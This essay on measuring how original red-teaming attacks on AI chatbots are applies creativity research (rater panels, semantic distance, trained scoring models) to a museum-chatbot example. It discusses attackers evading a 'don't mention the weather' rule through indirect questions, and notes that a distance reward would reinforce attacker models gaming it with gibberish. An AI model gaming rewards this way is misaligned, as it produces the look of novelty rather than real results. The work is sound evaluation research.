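| 10 | 2 | .69 |
| 3 | 4 | .79 |
| 1 | 8 | .82 |

With two objects, reliability never exceeds .71, however many raters there are. A single rater who scores eight objects is more reliable than ten raters who score two. Hass and colleagues conclude that three raters need four objects, or at least eight prompts if the task is to imagine the consequences of something strange, such as people no longer needing sleep.

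Snapshot scores were much less reliable here, at .33 for three raters and two objects. By the same formula, three raters could not exceed .74, however many objects they scored. Silvia and colleagues found a reliability of .83 for snapshots, but they used a different statistic and raters experienced in scoring such tasks. Snapshots may be hard for beginners, who have to decide for themselves how to weigh one brilliant idea against nine dull ones.

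The formula describes scores for people, and the nearest equivalent in red-teaming is a score for an attacker. A tester comparing how inventive two attackers are should probably run both against more targets before hiring more raters. But if the tester wants to know how original one attack is, there are no other targets to average over, so only more or better raters will help.

### Correcting for harsh raters

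Raters' harshness matters again when someone sets a cut-off score. Suppose the museum decides to investigate every attack that scores at least 4 out of 5. A harsh rater might send it ten attacks and a generous one sixty, even if both rank the attacks in the same order. Hass and colleagues calculated a second reliability for absolute decisions like this, and it was only .47 for three raters and two objects.

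Item response theory, the branch of educational testing that supplied the model of how easily uses come to mind, offers a correction. Pellegrino and colleagues applied it to the raters of the paper clip, garbage bag and rope answers. In the model that fitted best, the probability that a rater gives an idea a mark of *k* or higher is

*P*(mark ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*aθ* + *d*ₖ)))

Here *θ* is the idea's originality, *a* is how sharply the rater distinguishes between ideas, and *d*ₖ is how readily the rater gives a mark of *k*. For the top mark of 5, the three raters had *d* values of −3.84, −5.48 and −8.14, from most generous to harshest. If an idea is original enough that *aθ* is 5 for all three, the most generous rater gives it the top mark about 76% of the time, the middle one 38% and the harshest 4%.

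Those differences are large, but participants' corrected and uncorrected scores correlated above .99, because every rater had marked every answer and so the harsh rater lowered everyone's scores alike. Pellegrino and colleagues then randomly deleted a third of the ratings, leaving two for each answer. The resulting scores still correlated at .97 with the originals, with or without the correction.

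That last result is encouraging for studies in which not every rater can mark every attack, but it applies to scores averaged over all of a person's answers, where harsh and generous ratings tend to cancel out. A single attack marked by the two harshest raters has no generous ratings to offset theirs. The correction is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when scoring single attacks, especially if different raters mark different batches.

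### Agreement is not validity

Hennessey and colleagues hold that in Amabile's method, agreement between judges is validity by definition. On their view, a collage is highly creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, think agreement shows only that the judges are responding to something in common, which could be a shared bias or a shared misunderstanding of the instructions.

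Kaufman and colleagues' own experiment shows that a panel's ratings can be highly reliable even when its individual raters agree little. They asked 205 students to write very short science-fiction poems, and had 10 published poets and 106 other students rate them for creativity. The reliability was .83 for the poets and .94 for the student raters. The students' figure is higher because there were about ten times as many of them, and the formula gives a higher reliability for a larger panel. For a panel of ten, the students' reliability falls to .58. These figures imply an average correlation of about .33 between two poets and about .12 between two students.

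The students' and poets' average ratings correlated at only .21. Both averages were reliable, and correcting for the remaining random error raises the correlation only to about .24, so error can't explain the low correlation. The students shared a standard, but it was mostly different from the poets'.

Raters can be wrong about originality relative to a stated reference set, whereas for poems one can reasonably say that there is no right answer beyond what informed people think. For example, three raters who have never seen an old forum post describing an attack may all agree that the attack is new, but anyone who finds the post in the reference set can show that it isn't.

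### Experts, novices and very strange ideas

The gap between experts and novices is sometimes narrower than it was for the poems. In Amabile's early comparison of artists, art teachers and psychologists, the groups' ratings of children's collages correlated at .44 to .65. Teenagers selected for a summer programme for gifted writers agreed with adult experts at .78 on poems and .77 on stories. According to Cseh and Jeffries, film critics and ordinary viewers agree very closely about films, although the critics give lower marks. People with intermediate expertise could adequately replace experts in judging writing but not engineering designs.

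Expertise seems to matter more as the work becomes more specialised. Uses for everyday objects are relatively easy to judge, and the scores from Hass and colleagues' untrained raters correlated at .80 for a brick and .82 for a knife with those from trained raters who had scored the same answers years before. But for the consequences of no longer needing sleep, the correlation between the two groups was −.10. A tester who has checked untrained raters on one task therefore can't assume that they will be suitable for another.

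Some training may close the gap between nonexperts and experts. Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran showed nonexperts 16 drawings together with the marks experts had given them. On a new set of drawings, the nonexperts' ratings correlated at .91 with the experts'. This method breaks Amabile's rule against training judges, but Hennessey and colleagues accept it when a researcher wants nonexperts to stand in for experts.

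Raters, expert or not, may also mark down the most radical ideas because they don't know what to make of them. Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025), in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, cite work by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues in which people evaluated creative ideas less favourably when their surroundings were uncertain. This evidence is only indirect, since it concerns how people in organisations value ideas and not how they score originality. Kaufman and colleagues do concede that later generations may overturn experts' verdicts, especially on work that changes a whole field.

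Rating scales also work less well for exceptional ideas. Silvia and colleagues' snapshot raters rarely gave a 4 or a 5. Pellegrino and colleagues found that snapshot ratings became imprecise for the most original lists, and suggest a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one. Asking a narrower question might also help. A rater asked how creative a baffling attack is may mark it down for being strange. That would be harder to do if the rater were asked how much the attack differs from a given list of known attacks.

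### Baer's objection

The psychologist John Baer thinks all this effort on scoring is misdirected. In *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution* (2008), a reply to an earlier paper by Silvia's group, he argues that there may be no general creative ability for such tests to measure. When he had experts rate the same people's work in several fields, the ratings hardly correlated across fields, and what correlation there was tended to disappear once he controlled for IQ. If people's creativity with poems is only weakly related to their creativity with recipes, then no method of scoring uses for a brick can measure how creative they are in general.

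He also criticizes the evidence for the new scores. He considers the link between personality and creativity tenuous, which would weaken the 48.3% result as evidence of validity. Counting only arts subjects as creative implies that students of art history are more creative than students of mathematics. He would have preferred a comparison of the scores with expert ratings of stories or collages by the same students.

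The criticism of the evidence seems largely right to me, though Baer acknowledges that whether there is a general creative ability is still unresolved. His argument doesn't undermine a rating of a single attack, which makes no claim about anyone's general ability. But it is a serious problem for a claim that one attacker is more inventive than another if the tester has tried both only on a museum chatbot. In Hass and colleagues' estimates, the students' relative performance shifted between a brick and a knife almost as much as the students differed overall (.139 against .167), and two chatbots may have much less in common than two household objects.

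Baer also points out that when judges compare items with one another, their scores hold only for that batch and that panel, since a mediocre poem looks good among bad ones. The same applies to attacks, so a 4 from the museum's January panel doesn't mean the same as a 4 from its December panel. If both batches included the same few dozen old attacks, the museum could see how far the standard had moved.

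### Scoring ideas that are meant to harm

The closest human precedent for scoring attacks is research on malevolent creativity, where psychologists have had to score the originality of creative ideas intended to damage others. Some researchers simply counted how many of the uses a person listed for a brick were as a weapon. Few people offer such uses unprompted, and those who do may just be listing everything they can think of.

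Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues describe tests that explicitly call for harmful ideas. In a typical item, people are told that they helped a neighbour renovate a flat for money, and that the neighbour now insists they imagined the whole thing. They then have a limited time to think of creative ways to take revenge. Raters score each idea for originality and, separately, for malevolence. The total score is the number of malevolent ideas that are at least moderately original.

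The two scores seem to measure different things. People with more psychopathic or sadistic personalities report more malevolent creativity in questionnaires, but this link shrinks or disappears when other people rate the originality of their ideas, so wanting to do harm apparently doesn't make someone's ideas more original.

Testers could copy the separate scores, but should be wary of the total, which is a count and so has the fluency problem. Harmfulness also differs from effectiveness. Nobody carries out the revenge, so raters can only judge how bad it sounds, whereas a tester can send an attack to the target and see what happens.

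Two findings from this research have close parallels in AI models. Police officers working in a maximum-security prison came up with more malevolent ideas than the inmates did, possibly because they had seen so many crimes. Their high scores may reflect memory rather than invention, and the same problem arises with an attacker model that has been exposed to published attacks. Some participants also declined the task, with answers such as "I will not think of anything unethical". Attacker models sometimes refuse too, and a scorer who gives a refusal zero for originality mistakes it for an inability to produce original ideas.

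### Who could rate attacks, and what they would need to see

Hennessey and colleagues say that almost anyone can judge collages, but that far fewer people are suitable judges in specialised fields such as physics and computer programming. They suggest that judges should know at least as much about the field as the people whose work they are judging. Attacks on AI systems seem closer to programming than to collages, so suitable raters are people who have tested similar systems and know the published attacks. The museum's front-desk staff would notice an odd question from a visitor, but wouldn't know that the trick behind it had been in catalogues of attacks for years.

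The most eminent experts may not be the best judges either. Professional artists who rated three works by each student in a group saw no significant differences in creativity among a student's works, although the students and their peers did. Kaufman and colleagues similarly suggest that science teachers may be better judges of school science fairs than Nobel laureates. A panel of five to ten working testers would fit the usual advice on panel size. Cheaper raters could replace the panel if their ratings matched the panel's on a trial sample, perhaps after they had seen examples with the panel's marks, as in Dollinger and Shafran's study.

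Raters would need to see the target's instructions as well as the attack. A message asking about a painting of a storm looks like an ordinary visitor's question to someone who doesn't know that the chatbot must not mention the weather.

Raters would also need the reference set in a usable form. Nobody can keep 20,000 old messages in mind, but a rater could work from a list of the known strategy clusters, with an example of each and how often it has occurred. Without such a list, raters will probably judge originality against the batch in front of them. Hass and colleagues kept the word "common" out of their scale because raters might call a use common if it kept turning up in their batch. Similarly, a rater who reads 800 questions about clothing will be tired of them by the end, even if nobody had tried the idea before.

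Raters shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an attack, because knowing could plausibly affect their ratings. In one of Beth Hennessey's experiments, judges who were told the ages of the people who made the collages gave higher creativity ratings than judges who were told nothing, even when the ages were false.

It is harder to decide whether to tell raters if the attack worked. Raters who know it succeeded may rate it as more original, which would mix two scores that testers want to keep separate. But without that information, they may dismiss an effective string of gibberish as noise. The museum could collect one rating before revealing the result and another afterward, and keep both.

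## Scoring originality by distance in meaning

A panel of working testers can rate a few hundred attacks, but not 100,000. Psychologists had the same problem when scoring people's ideas for how to use a brick, and many now use a program that measures how far each answer is in meaning from the object. Texts seldom mention ropes and wigs together, so using a rope as a wig gets a high score. The program needs neither raters nor a sample of other people's answers. Its scores agree fairly well with human ratings when researchers average them over everything a person wrote, but much less well for single answers, and testers usually want to score single attacks.

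### Remote associations

The idea goes back to the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, who argued in 1962 that people create by combining things they associate with one another, and that a combination is more creative if its parts are more remote. Most people who hear "table" think of "chair". Mednick thought that for some people such common associations are so strong that little else comes to mind, while people with weaker ones also think of more remote words, perhaps "raft". His Remote Associates Test, based on this theory, gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese").

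Mednick also required a creative combination to be useful or to meet some requirement. Distance scores keep the remoteness and drop the requirement.

### From words to a distance

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Some programs build embeddings by counting which words occur in the same documents, while others learn to predict a word from the words around it. *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* (Beaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "pen", which tends to occur in the same contexts as "paper" but not "boat", and so lies near "paper" and far from "boat".

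If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two texts, the semantic distance between them is

distance = 1 − cos θ = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here θ is the angle between the embeddings, **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |**a**| and |**b**| are their lengths. The distance is 0 if the embeddings point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

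Dumas, Doherty and Organisciak (2020), in *The psychology of professional and student actors*, illustrate distance in meaning with two uses for a shovel. "Dig a hole" makes a small angle with "shovel", and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" makes a wider one. If the wider angle is 68 degrees, its cosine is .37 and the distance is .63. With embeddings of only two numbers, "shovel" could be (1, 0) and the tennis-ball answer (.37, .93). Both have a length of about 1, so the cosine is just 1 × .37 + 0 × .93 = .37.

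### What each score compares

Researchers have built several scores on this formula, and they take different inputs.

| Score | Input | What the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| SemDis | A prompt and one response | Distance from the prompt to the whole response, combined across five embeddings |
| Maximum associative distance | A prompt and one response | Distance from the prompt to the most distant single word in the response |
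| Divergent semantic integration | A story or other longer text, without a prompt | Average distance between the words of the text |
| Divergent Association Task | Ten nouns that a person has tried to make as different as possible | Average distance between seven of the nouns |

SemDis is a free online tool that uses five embeddings built from different bodies of text, including school textbooks, film subtitles, news and Wikipedia, because two words that often occur together in films may rarely do so in textbooks. To represent an answer of several words, SemDis can add the words' embeddings together or multiply them, number by number, and this choice changes the results a great deal.

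In *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, Yu, Beaty and colleagues score an answer by its maximum associative distance, the distance from the prompt to the answer's most distant word, instead of combining the words. For the answer "breakdance platform" to the prompt "box", the score is the distance from "box" to "breakdance", because "platform" is closer to "box". They reason that the creative part of an answer often lies in one key word.

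Divergent semantic integration, which Dan Johnson and colleagues developed for short stories, gives a high score to a text that brings together words from distant subjects. It could score a long attack without anyone specifying a prompt. But it measures how mixed the contents of one message are, so the score doesn't depend on how many people have sent that message before.

The Divergent Association Task asks for unrelated nouns rather than uses or stories. The score is the average distance in meaning between seven nouns, taken over all 21 pairs and multiplied by 100. It therefore measures the diversity of the list, not the originality of any word on it. *S-DAT* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) extended the task beyond English by replacing its embedding with a multilingual one.

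### How well the scores agree with raters

SemDis's developers compared its scores with human ratings in five studies, using the multiplication rule for multi-word answers.

| Study | People | Task | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | Uses for a box and a rope | .91 |
| 2 | 142 | Uses for a box and a rope | .75 |
| 3 | 133 | Uses for a brick, for ten minutes | .45 |
| 4 | 62 and 56 | A creative verb to go with a noun | Novelty: .73 and .95; creativity: .49 and .73 |
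| 5 | 58 | Four creative associations with a noun | .85 |

The high correlations in the first two studies were calculated across people rather than individual answers. They are also latent correlations, which means that measurement error has been removed. When Yu and colleagues scored the same data with the same multiplication rule but correlated one estimated score per person, the first three figures fell to .61, .53 and .40. They had first tried a model like the original one, but it sometimes gave impossible results, such as correlations above 1.

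Averaging can turn weak agreement on single answers into strong agreement on people. Suppose 10% of the variation in both the program's scores and the raters' scores comes from stable differences between people, on which the two agree perfectly, and the rest is unrelated noise. The scores correlate at only .10 for single answers. If everyone gives 20 answers and the researcher averages them, most of the noise cancels and the correlation rises to .1/(.1 + .9/20) = .69. Such a program could be useful to a researcher comparing people, but it would give very little help to a museum deciding which of 1,000 messages to read first.

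The published figures for single answers are low. *Measuring Constructive Creativity in AI-Augmented Work* (Patel, 2026) cites a range of .12 to .26 for pure distance scores. Language models trained on raters' scores reach .81, which is why Open Scoring's *Semantic Scoring* page now recommends trained models for most uses, though it also offers a distance tool.

Maximum associative distance agrees with raters better than the multiplication rule does. In the three SemDis datasets on object uses, its scores for each person correlated with raters' scores at .74, .67 and .50. For individual answers of two or more words, the correlation was .29, compared with about zero (−.04) for the multiplication rule. Nearly half of the 7,097 answers were single words, which tended to score low with both the raters and the multiplication rule. SemDis's agreement with raters may therefore have come largely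 from separating one-word answers from longer ones.

Raters' scores also correlated more strongly than distance did with other signs of creativity. In the first three SemDis studies, openness to experience correlated at .30, .48 and .57 with raters' scores but only .03, .24 and .19 with distance. Real-life creative behaviour correlated at .43 with raters' scores and .21 with distance in the first study, and with neither in the second. The developers accept that distance measures novelty and is only a proxy for creativity. This matters less for attacks, because testers would record effectiveness separately anyway.

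### Choosing the objects

Some objects work much better than others with distance scoring. Beaty and colleagues analysed 46 objects using data from 175 people in a brain scanner, each of whom had 12 seconds to think of one creative use for each of 23 objects. They looked for a set of objects where a person whose distance score was high on one tended to score high on the rest. Only 13 qualified: belt, brick, broom, bucket, candle, clock, comb, knife, lamp, pencil, pillow, purse and sock.

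Scores across the 13 objects had a reliability of .64 to .70, depending on how the researchers handled missing data. Reliability was .79 in a new sample of 151 students, who had 30 seconds per object. In the scanner data, people's average distance scores correlated at .35 with their average ratings. This correlation isn't corrected for measurement error and is far below the .91 from the first SemDis study, although the people came from the same project.

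Beaty and colleagues recommend using as many of these objects as time allows. They also advise researchers to tell participants to be creative, to prevent people who give more answers from automatically scoring higher, and to choose a scoring method that suits the study's purpose. Finally, they recommend avoiding prompts of more than one word, such as "guitar string", because none passed the selection and some had scores that correlated negatively with the rest.

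That last finding is worrying for red-teaming, where the prompt would be a whole sentence describing the unwanted behaviour. Newer embedding models process whole sentences and may not have this problem, but a tester should check, which is easy to do by describing the same goal in five ways and seeing whether the attacks still rank in the same order.

To deal with fluency, Beaty and colleagues suggest options such as averaging a person's answers or taking the most distant one. The choice can change which group scores higher. Dumas and colleagues tested 296 professional actors, acting students and non-actors with ten objects. The non-actors scored higher than the students on average distance (.06 against −.29, in standard deviations from the overall mean) but lower on their most distant answers (−.19 against −.04). The students had given more answers, so they had more chances to produce a distant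 one.

### Long answers and short ones

Distance scores change with the length of an answer even when the idea stays the same. *Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to Divergent Thinking is Biased by Elaboration* showed this by simulation, and researchers now call the effect elaboration bias. When a program adds word embeddings together, longer answers come out closer to the prompt.

*Are longer verbal expressions really semantically more similar to each other* (Forthmann, Günther and colleagues, 2020) traces the bias to embeddings in which some dimensions don't average to zero across all words. All word vectors therefore share a small component. Adding vectors together accumulates this component, while the parts that differ between words partly cancel.

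A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose every word's embedding has a length of 1, that a share *s* of its squared length is common to all words, and that the words have nothing else in common. The expected cosine between a one-word prompt and an answer of *n* unrelated words is then roughly

cosine = *ns* / √(*n*²*s* + *n*(1 − *s*))

With *s* = .1, the distance is .90 for one word, .82 for four and .71 for fifty. The longer text appears more closely related to the prompt, even though none of the words is related to it.

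The direction of the bias can depend on how the program combines embeddings. In the first SemDis study, the number of words in an answer correlated at −.25 with distance when the program added embeddings and at +.47 when it multiplied them. Raters also favoured longer answers (+.41). Switching from adding to multiplying moved the latent correlation between distance and ratings from −.37 to +.91, which suggests that length was responsible for much of the change. Haase and colleagues describe elaboration bias as inflating the scores of long answers, but the simulations of added embeddings found the opposite, so anyone who corrects for length should first check whether their own score favours long or short answers.

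Researchers can reduce the bias by removing stop words such as "and" and "for", which carry little meaning, and by using simulations to estimate and subtract the bias that remains. Forthmann and colleagues also tried adjusting the embeddings so that each column of numbers centres on zero. One such adjustment, applied to an older type of embedding, gave the best results in 8 of 12 benchmark checks. However, those checks covered tasks such as recognising synonyms and did not test creativity.

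Yu and colleagues consider some effects of length legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more ideas. They argue that an answer should score at least as high as its best part. Maximum associative distance follows this rule, and its scores rise with length much as raters' scores do.

The argument is reasonable for uses of a box, which seldom run to more than eight words, but it works badly for attacks. If one word in ten is very remote from the prompt, an eight-word answer has a 57% chance of containing at least one such word, and a fifty-word message has a 99% chance, so nearly every long attack would score close to the maximum. Models can also easily write longer attacks, and two of Tava's attackers did so as their attacks became less varied. A tester can check how serious the problem is by adding neutral sentences to some old attacks and scoring them again. A large change in the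 scores would mean that they partly measure length.

### Changing the embedding changes the ranking

Haase and colleagues used a different embedding to rescore data from the original Divergent Association Task, including responses from 8,498 people in a large Australian study. Although the word lists were the same, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only .60 to .67 across three samples. At a correlation of .65, assuming normally distributed scores, only about 43% of the people in the top tenth by one embedding would be in the top tenth by the other.

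It isn't clear which embedding is better. In the two student samples, the original scores correlated at .32 with originality on the Alternate Uses Task, and the new ones at .17 and .24. The new scores also correlated more weakly with a test of convergent thinking, in which people look for one fitting answer. Haase and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a test of divergent thinking shouldn't measure convergent thinking. But the new scores may simply measure both kinds of thinking less well.

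The measured distance between two words can also depend on the language they are written in. To choose an embedding model, Haase and colleagues translated 100 English nouns into other languages and compared the distances between all the pairs, about 5,000 in each language. The distances varied considerably between languages with several of the eight models they tried, including one from OpenAI. They chose an IBM model because its distances were the most stable. With a less stable model, an attacker that switched from English to Japanese could appear more original even if it had only translated its old messages.

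SemDis combines five embeddings to reduce the effect of any one embedding's quirks. This doesn't correct faults they share, and equal weights may not be best. *Semantic Spaces are not Created Equal* (Forthmann, Beaty and Johnson, 2023) addresses how to weight them. Testers scoring attacks should at least repeat the scoring with a second embedding and report whether the conclusions hold.

### Distant nonsense and clever ideas close to home

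Random words are usually far from the prompt in meaning, so nonsense tends to get a high distance score. In an experiment that Beaty and colleagues describe, people were asked to think of common, creative or random verbs to go with a noun. The common verbs had the lowest distances and the random verbs the highest, with the creative ones in between. A program that picks the most distant answers from a mixture of all three would therefore tend to pick the random ones. In the fourth SemDis study, distance correlated at −.81 and −.93 with raters' judgements of whether a verb was appropriate.

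The developers of SemDis warn that people could cheat the Alternate Uses Task by typing unrelated words, and advise researchers to screen the answers. Most people don't cheat when told to be creative, but training an attacker with a distance reward would reinforce cheating, just as a rarity reward would. Scoring each attacker by its most distant message makes the problem worse, because the most distant of 10,000 messages is quite likely to be gibberish.

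Patel proposes scoring fit separately from spread. In his framework, a program checks whether a set of associated words fits its intended targets better than random ones. On 144 items from the Remote Associates Test, correct solutions were more similar to their cues than expected by chance. He had also expected the spread between the cue words to predict how hard an item was, but it didn't. The framework so far handles only single words. For attacks, trying the message on the target is a simpler way to check fit.

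Good ideas can also be close in meaning to the prompt. Rubbing a candle on a stuck zip is a clever use, but it may score low because "wax" is close in meaning to "candle". "Candle parliament" is meaningless, yet it may score higher because its words are further apart. Filtering out nonsense would not raise the zip idea's score.

### Three distances for one attack

When people list uses for a brick, every answer responds to the same word, so the starting point for measuring distance is clear. For an attack, distance could be measured from at least three points: the harmful request behind it, the attacks people already know, or the attacker's own earlier messages. Research on distance scoring deals mostly with prompts and single words, so what follows is inferred from the formula, not from studies of attacks.

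Distance from the harmful request is the closest match to SemDis. For the museum's chatbot, the harmful request is to talk about the weather. A question about a painting of a storm is some distance from that request, and a question about the garden is probably further. This distance measures how indirect an attack is. It can't show whether an attack is new, because it is the same for the first clothing question and for an identical one sent 800 messages later. It is also high for harmless, unrelated questions, such as a visitor asking where the toilets are.

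Distance from known attacks comes closest to originality, because it depends on a reference set. If *R* is the museum's file of past tests, a natural score for an attack **a** is its distance from the nearest message **r** in the file:

novelty(**a**) = smallest value of 1 − cos(**a**, **r**) over all **r** in *R*

Using the average distance instead of the nearest would hide copying. Suppose the file holds 200 messages, where one is identical to the new attack and the other 199 are at a distance of .80. The average distance is .796, which looks original, but the nearest distance is 0. The nearest distance can only fall or stay the same as the file grows, so all attackers need to be scored against the same dated copy of the file, as with rarity scores.

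Distance from the attacker's own earlier output measures whether the attacker is still moving. Psychologists have a similar score for people, called forward flow, which measures how far each thought in a chain of associations is from the thoughts before it. Beaty and colleagues report that people with more forward flow also tend to get higher ratings on the Alternate Uses Task. For an attacker, a falling score would be an early sign that it has started to repeat itself. But an attacker that copied its messages from all over a catalogue would keep a high score too. (Averaging the distances between all the attacks in a set, regardless of order, gives a measure of the set's diversity.)

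The table shows plausible results for five messages to the museum's chatbot if its file already contains many questions about clothes.

| Message | From the request | From the museum's file | From the attacker's earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's first question about clothes | Medium | Low | High |
| Its 800th question about clothes | Medium | Low | Low |
| The first request for help with a crossword clue about rain | Low | Perhaps medium | High |
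| A question about where the toilets are | High | High, unless the file has one | High |
| A random string of letters | Probably high | Probably high | Probably high |

A single "semantic distance" for an attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says what the distance is measured from. If the tester averaged all three columns, the toilets and the random letters would rank highest.

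The crossword clue gets only "perhaps medium" in the second column because embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, while the originality of an attack often lies in how it works. If the file contains many messages about rain, the program may rate the clue as close to them even though nobody has tried a crossword before. If the attacker then sends crossword clues about snow, fog and sunburn, the program may rate them as further apart than four ordinary questions about clothes, although all the clues use the same trick.

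## Scoring originality with trained language models

A scoring model is a language model trained to predict how original people will find an idea, usually from thousands of ideas that raters have already scored. Distance programs have no such training. On uses for household objects, scoring models agree with raters much better than distance scores do, and they can score 100,000 responses. But people wrote nearly all the ideas used to train these models. In automated red-teaming, another language model writes the ideas, and there is evidence that the scores are then less trustworthy.

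### From rated answers to a scoring model

Researchers usually make a scoring model by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on one narrow task. Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025) describe in *CAP* how they built CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) this way. They gathered 136,621 answers to the Alternate Uses Task in 12 languages, along with raters' marks, and corrected the marks for harsh and generous raters. After removing exact duplicates, they used 70% of the answers for training and 10% for choosing settings, such as how long to train, and held back 20% for a final test.

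The researchers started with XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model. In each round of training, a program gave the model 16 answers, compared its predicted scores with the raters' and adjusted the model to shrink the errors. After 52,500 rounds, the researchers tested it on the held-back answers. In ten of the languages, the correlation between its scores and the raters' ranged from .65 (Russian) to .77 (German). It did worse in Arabic and Hebrew, which had the fewest answers, and only one person had rated the Arabic ones.

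CLAUS belongs to the Creativity Assessment Platform (CAP), a free website where researchers can set up creativity tests and score the answers. In July 2026, CAP added a second scorer for the same task, Ocsai (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence), by Peter Organisciak, Selcuk Acar and Denis Dumas. Its developers fine-tuned the original version from GPT-3 on 27,217 rated answers from nine datasets. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for single answers, Ocsai's scores correlated with raters' at up to .81, against about .20 for semantic distance. The project's website, Open Creativity Scoring, describes .81 as close to the level at which human raters agree.

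Ocsai writes its score as text, but first it assigns probabilities to many possible numbers. *Can You Trust AI Scores?* (2026), from Organisciak's newsletter The Creativity Byte, gives the example of using a paper clip to remove grout, which experts scored at 2.5. The model's top guess was 2.2, but 2.6 was equally likely, and the probability-weighted average of all possible scores was exactly 2.5. The probability of the top guess also measures confidence, and leaving out low-confidence answers improved accuracy in every model the developers tested. In *Know When to Trust*, Organisciak and Acar report that such techniques, including combining several models, raised the correlation with raters from .781 to .823.

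### New studies and merely prompted models

Held-back answers are a fairly easy test because they come from the same studies as the training data, with the same objects and largely the same raters. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, in which Ocsai, CLAUS and GPT-4 scored 49,391 rated answers collected from eight German studies. GPT-4 had no special training for the task. Its prompt contained a short definition of creativity and an instruction to give a score from 10 to 50, but no examples.

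| Scorer | Preparation for the task | Correlation with raters | Range across objects and studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | Fine-tuning on about 27,000 rated answers | .66 | .43 (car tyres) to .91 (brick) |
| GPT-4 | A prompt | .55 | .20 (car tyres) to .84 (pen) |
| CLAUS | Fine-tuning on rated answers in 12 languages | .46 | .26 (towel) to .66 (spoon) |

CLAUS's .46 is far below the .77 it achieved for German in its own test. Part of the drop may come from the method. Saretzki and colleagues adjusted for differences between objects and studies, so a scorer's result did not improve if its scores reflected that some objects attract more creative answers than others. Still, a general model with a short prompt did better than CLAUS, which was fine-tuned on far more rated answers than Ocsai. The amount of training data evidently matters less than expected, perhaps because GPT-4 is a much more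 capable model to begin with.

Saretzki and colleagues also compared the scorers with individual human raters in the five datasets that had at least three. They checked how well each rater's scores agreed with the overall judgement. Ocsai was the best rater in two datasets and the worst in one. GPT-4 was the worst in one and CLAUS in four. They conclude that a model could replace one human rater, which is a weaker claim than saying it could replace the whole panel.

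Prompting alone has also worked elsewhere. In *Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach*, Kern, Wu and Chao (2024) had GPT-4 explain its judgement of each Japanese answer before scoring it. Its scores correlated with people's at .62 for novelty but only .33 for value. The weak result for value matters less for attacks, because a tester can try an attack to see whether it works.

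But prompted scores have practical drawbacks. GPT-4 mostly used a handful of round numbers, such as 15, 20 and 30, even though Saretzki and colleagues had asked for finer distinctions. Its scores also depended on how many answers it received at once, so they sent each answer separately, which was slow and expensive. Kern and colleagues recommend sending several together because it is cheaper. A company can also change a commercial model without notice, so the same attack might score differently next year. Open Creativity Scoring's *Score with Ocsai* keeps several old versions available so that researchers can reproduce earlier results.

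### When a machine wrote the answers

Patterson and colleagues warned that their scoring models might misjudge AI-written answers, because they had trained the models only on answers from people. Domanti and colleagues tested how well such models work on 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, all in Italian. The answers and their human ratings came from *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), by Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues.

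In that study, 81 psychology students had three minutes per object to say their ideas aloud while a researcher wrote them down. ChatGPT-4o received the same instructions in 81 separate chats. It produced 3,548 answers, about 44 per chat, while the students produced 1,265, about 16 each. Two trained raters, who didn't know where the answers came from, rated each one from 1 to 5 for how uncommon, remote and clever it was, with a reliability of .93.

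Domanti and colleagues then had Ocsai, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o score the same answers, giving ChatGPT-4o the raters' instructions as a prompt. They used each scorer's own marks to split the students into a more creative and a less creative half. Finally, they cut every answer down to its core idea and had the three systems score it again. The table gives the average scores, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

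| Scorer | Text | ChatGPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | Full answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| Ocsai | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Ocsai | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

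For the full answers, the raters ranked the more creative students first and the machine second. All three automated systems ranked the machine first, even ahead of the students they had scored highest. Ocsai's mean scores correlated with the raters' at .59 on the students' answers, but at only .28 on the students' and machine's answers combined. A tester who had checked Ocsai only on human answers would not have seen this drop.

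The three systems agreed more closely with one another than Ocsai did with the raters. The systems' mean scores correlated at .61 to .77 across all the answers. Automated scorers may share a bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

Domanti and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, meaning that language models favour machine-written text over human text. The name fits ChatGPT-4o best, because it was scoring its own answers. The version of Ocsai they used is a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family. But CLAUS also favoured ChatGPT-4o's answers, even though it builds on an older model from a different company, so a scorer can prefer a model's style without being related to it.

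### How much of the preference is length?

Detail is a plausible cause, because language models tend to write longer answers than people speaking under a time limit. Domanti and colleagues quote an AI answer from another study that gives its core idea in the first three words, "Portable Zen Garden", then describes filling a shoe with sand and adding pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks.

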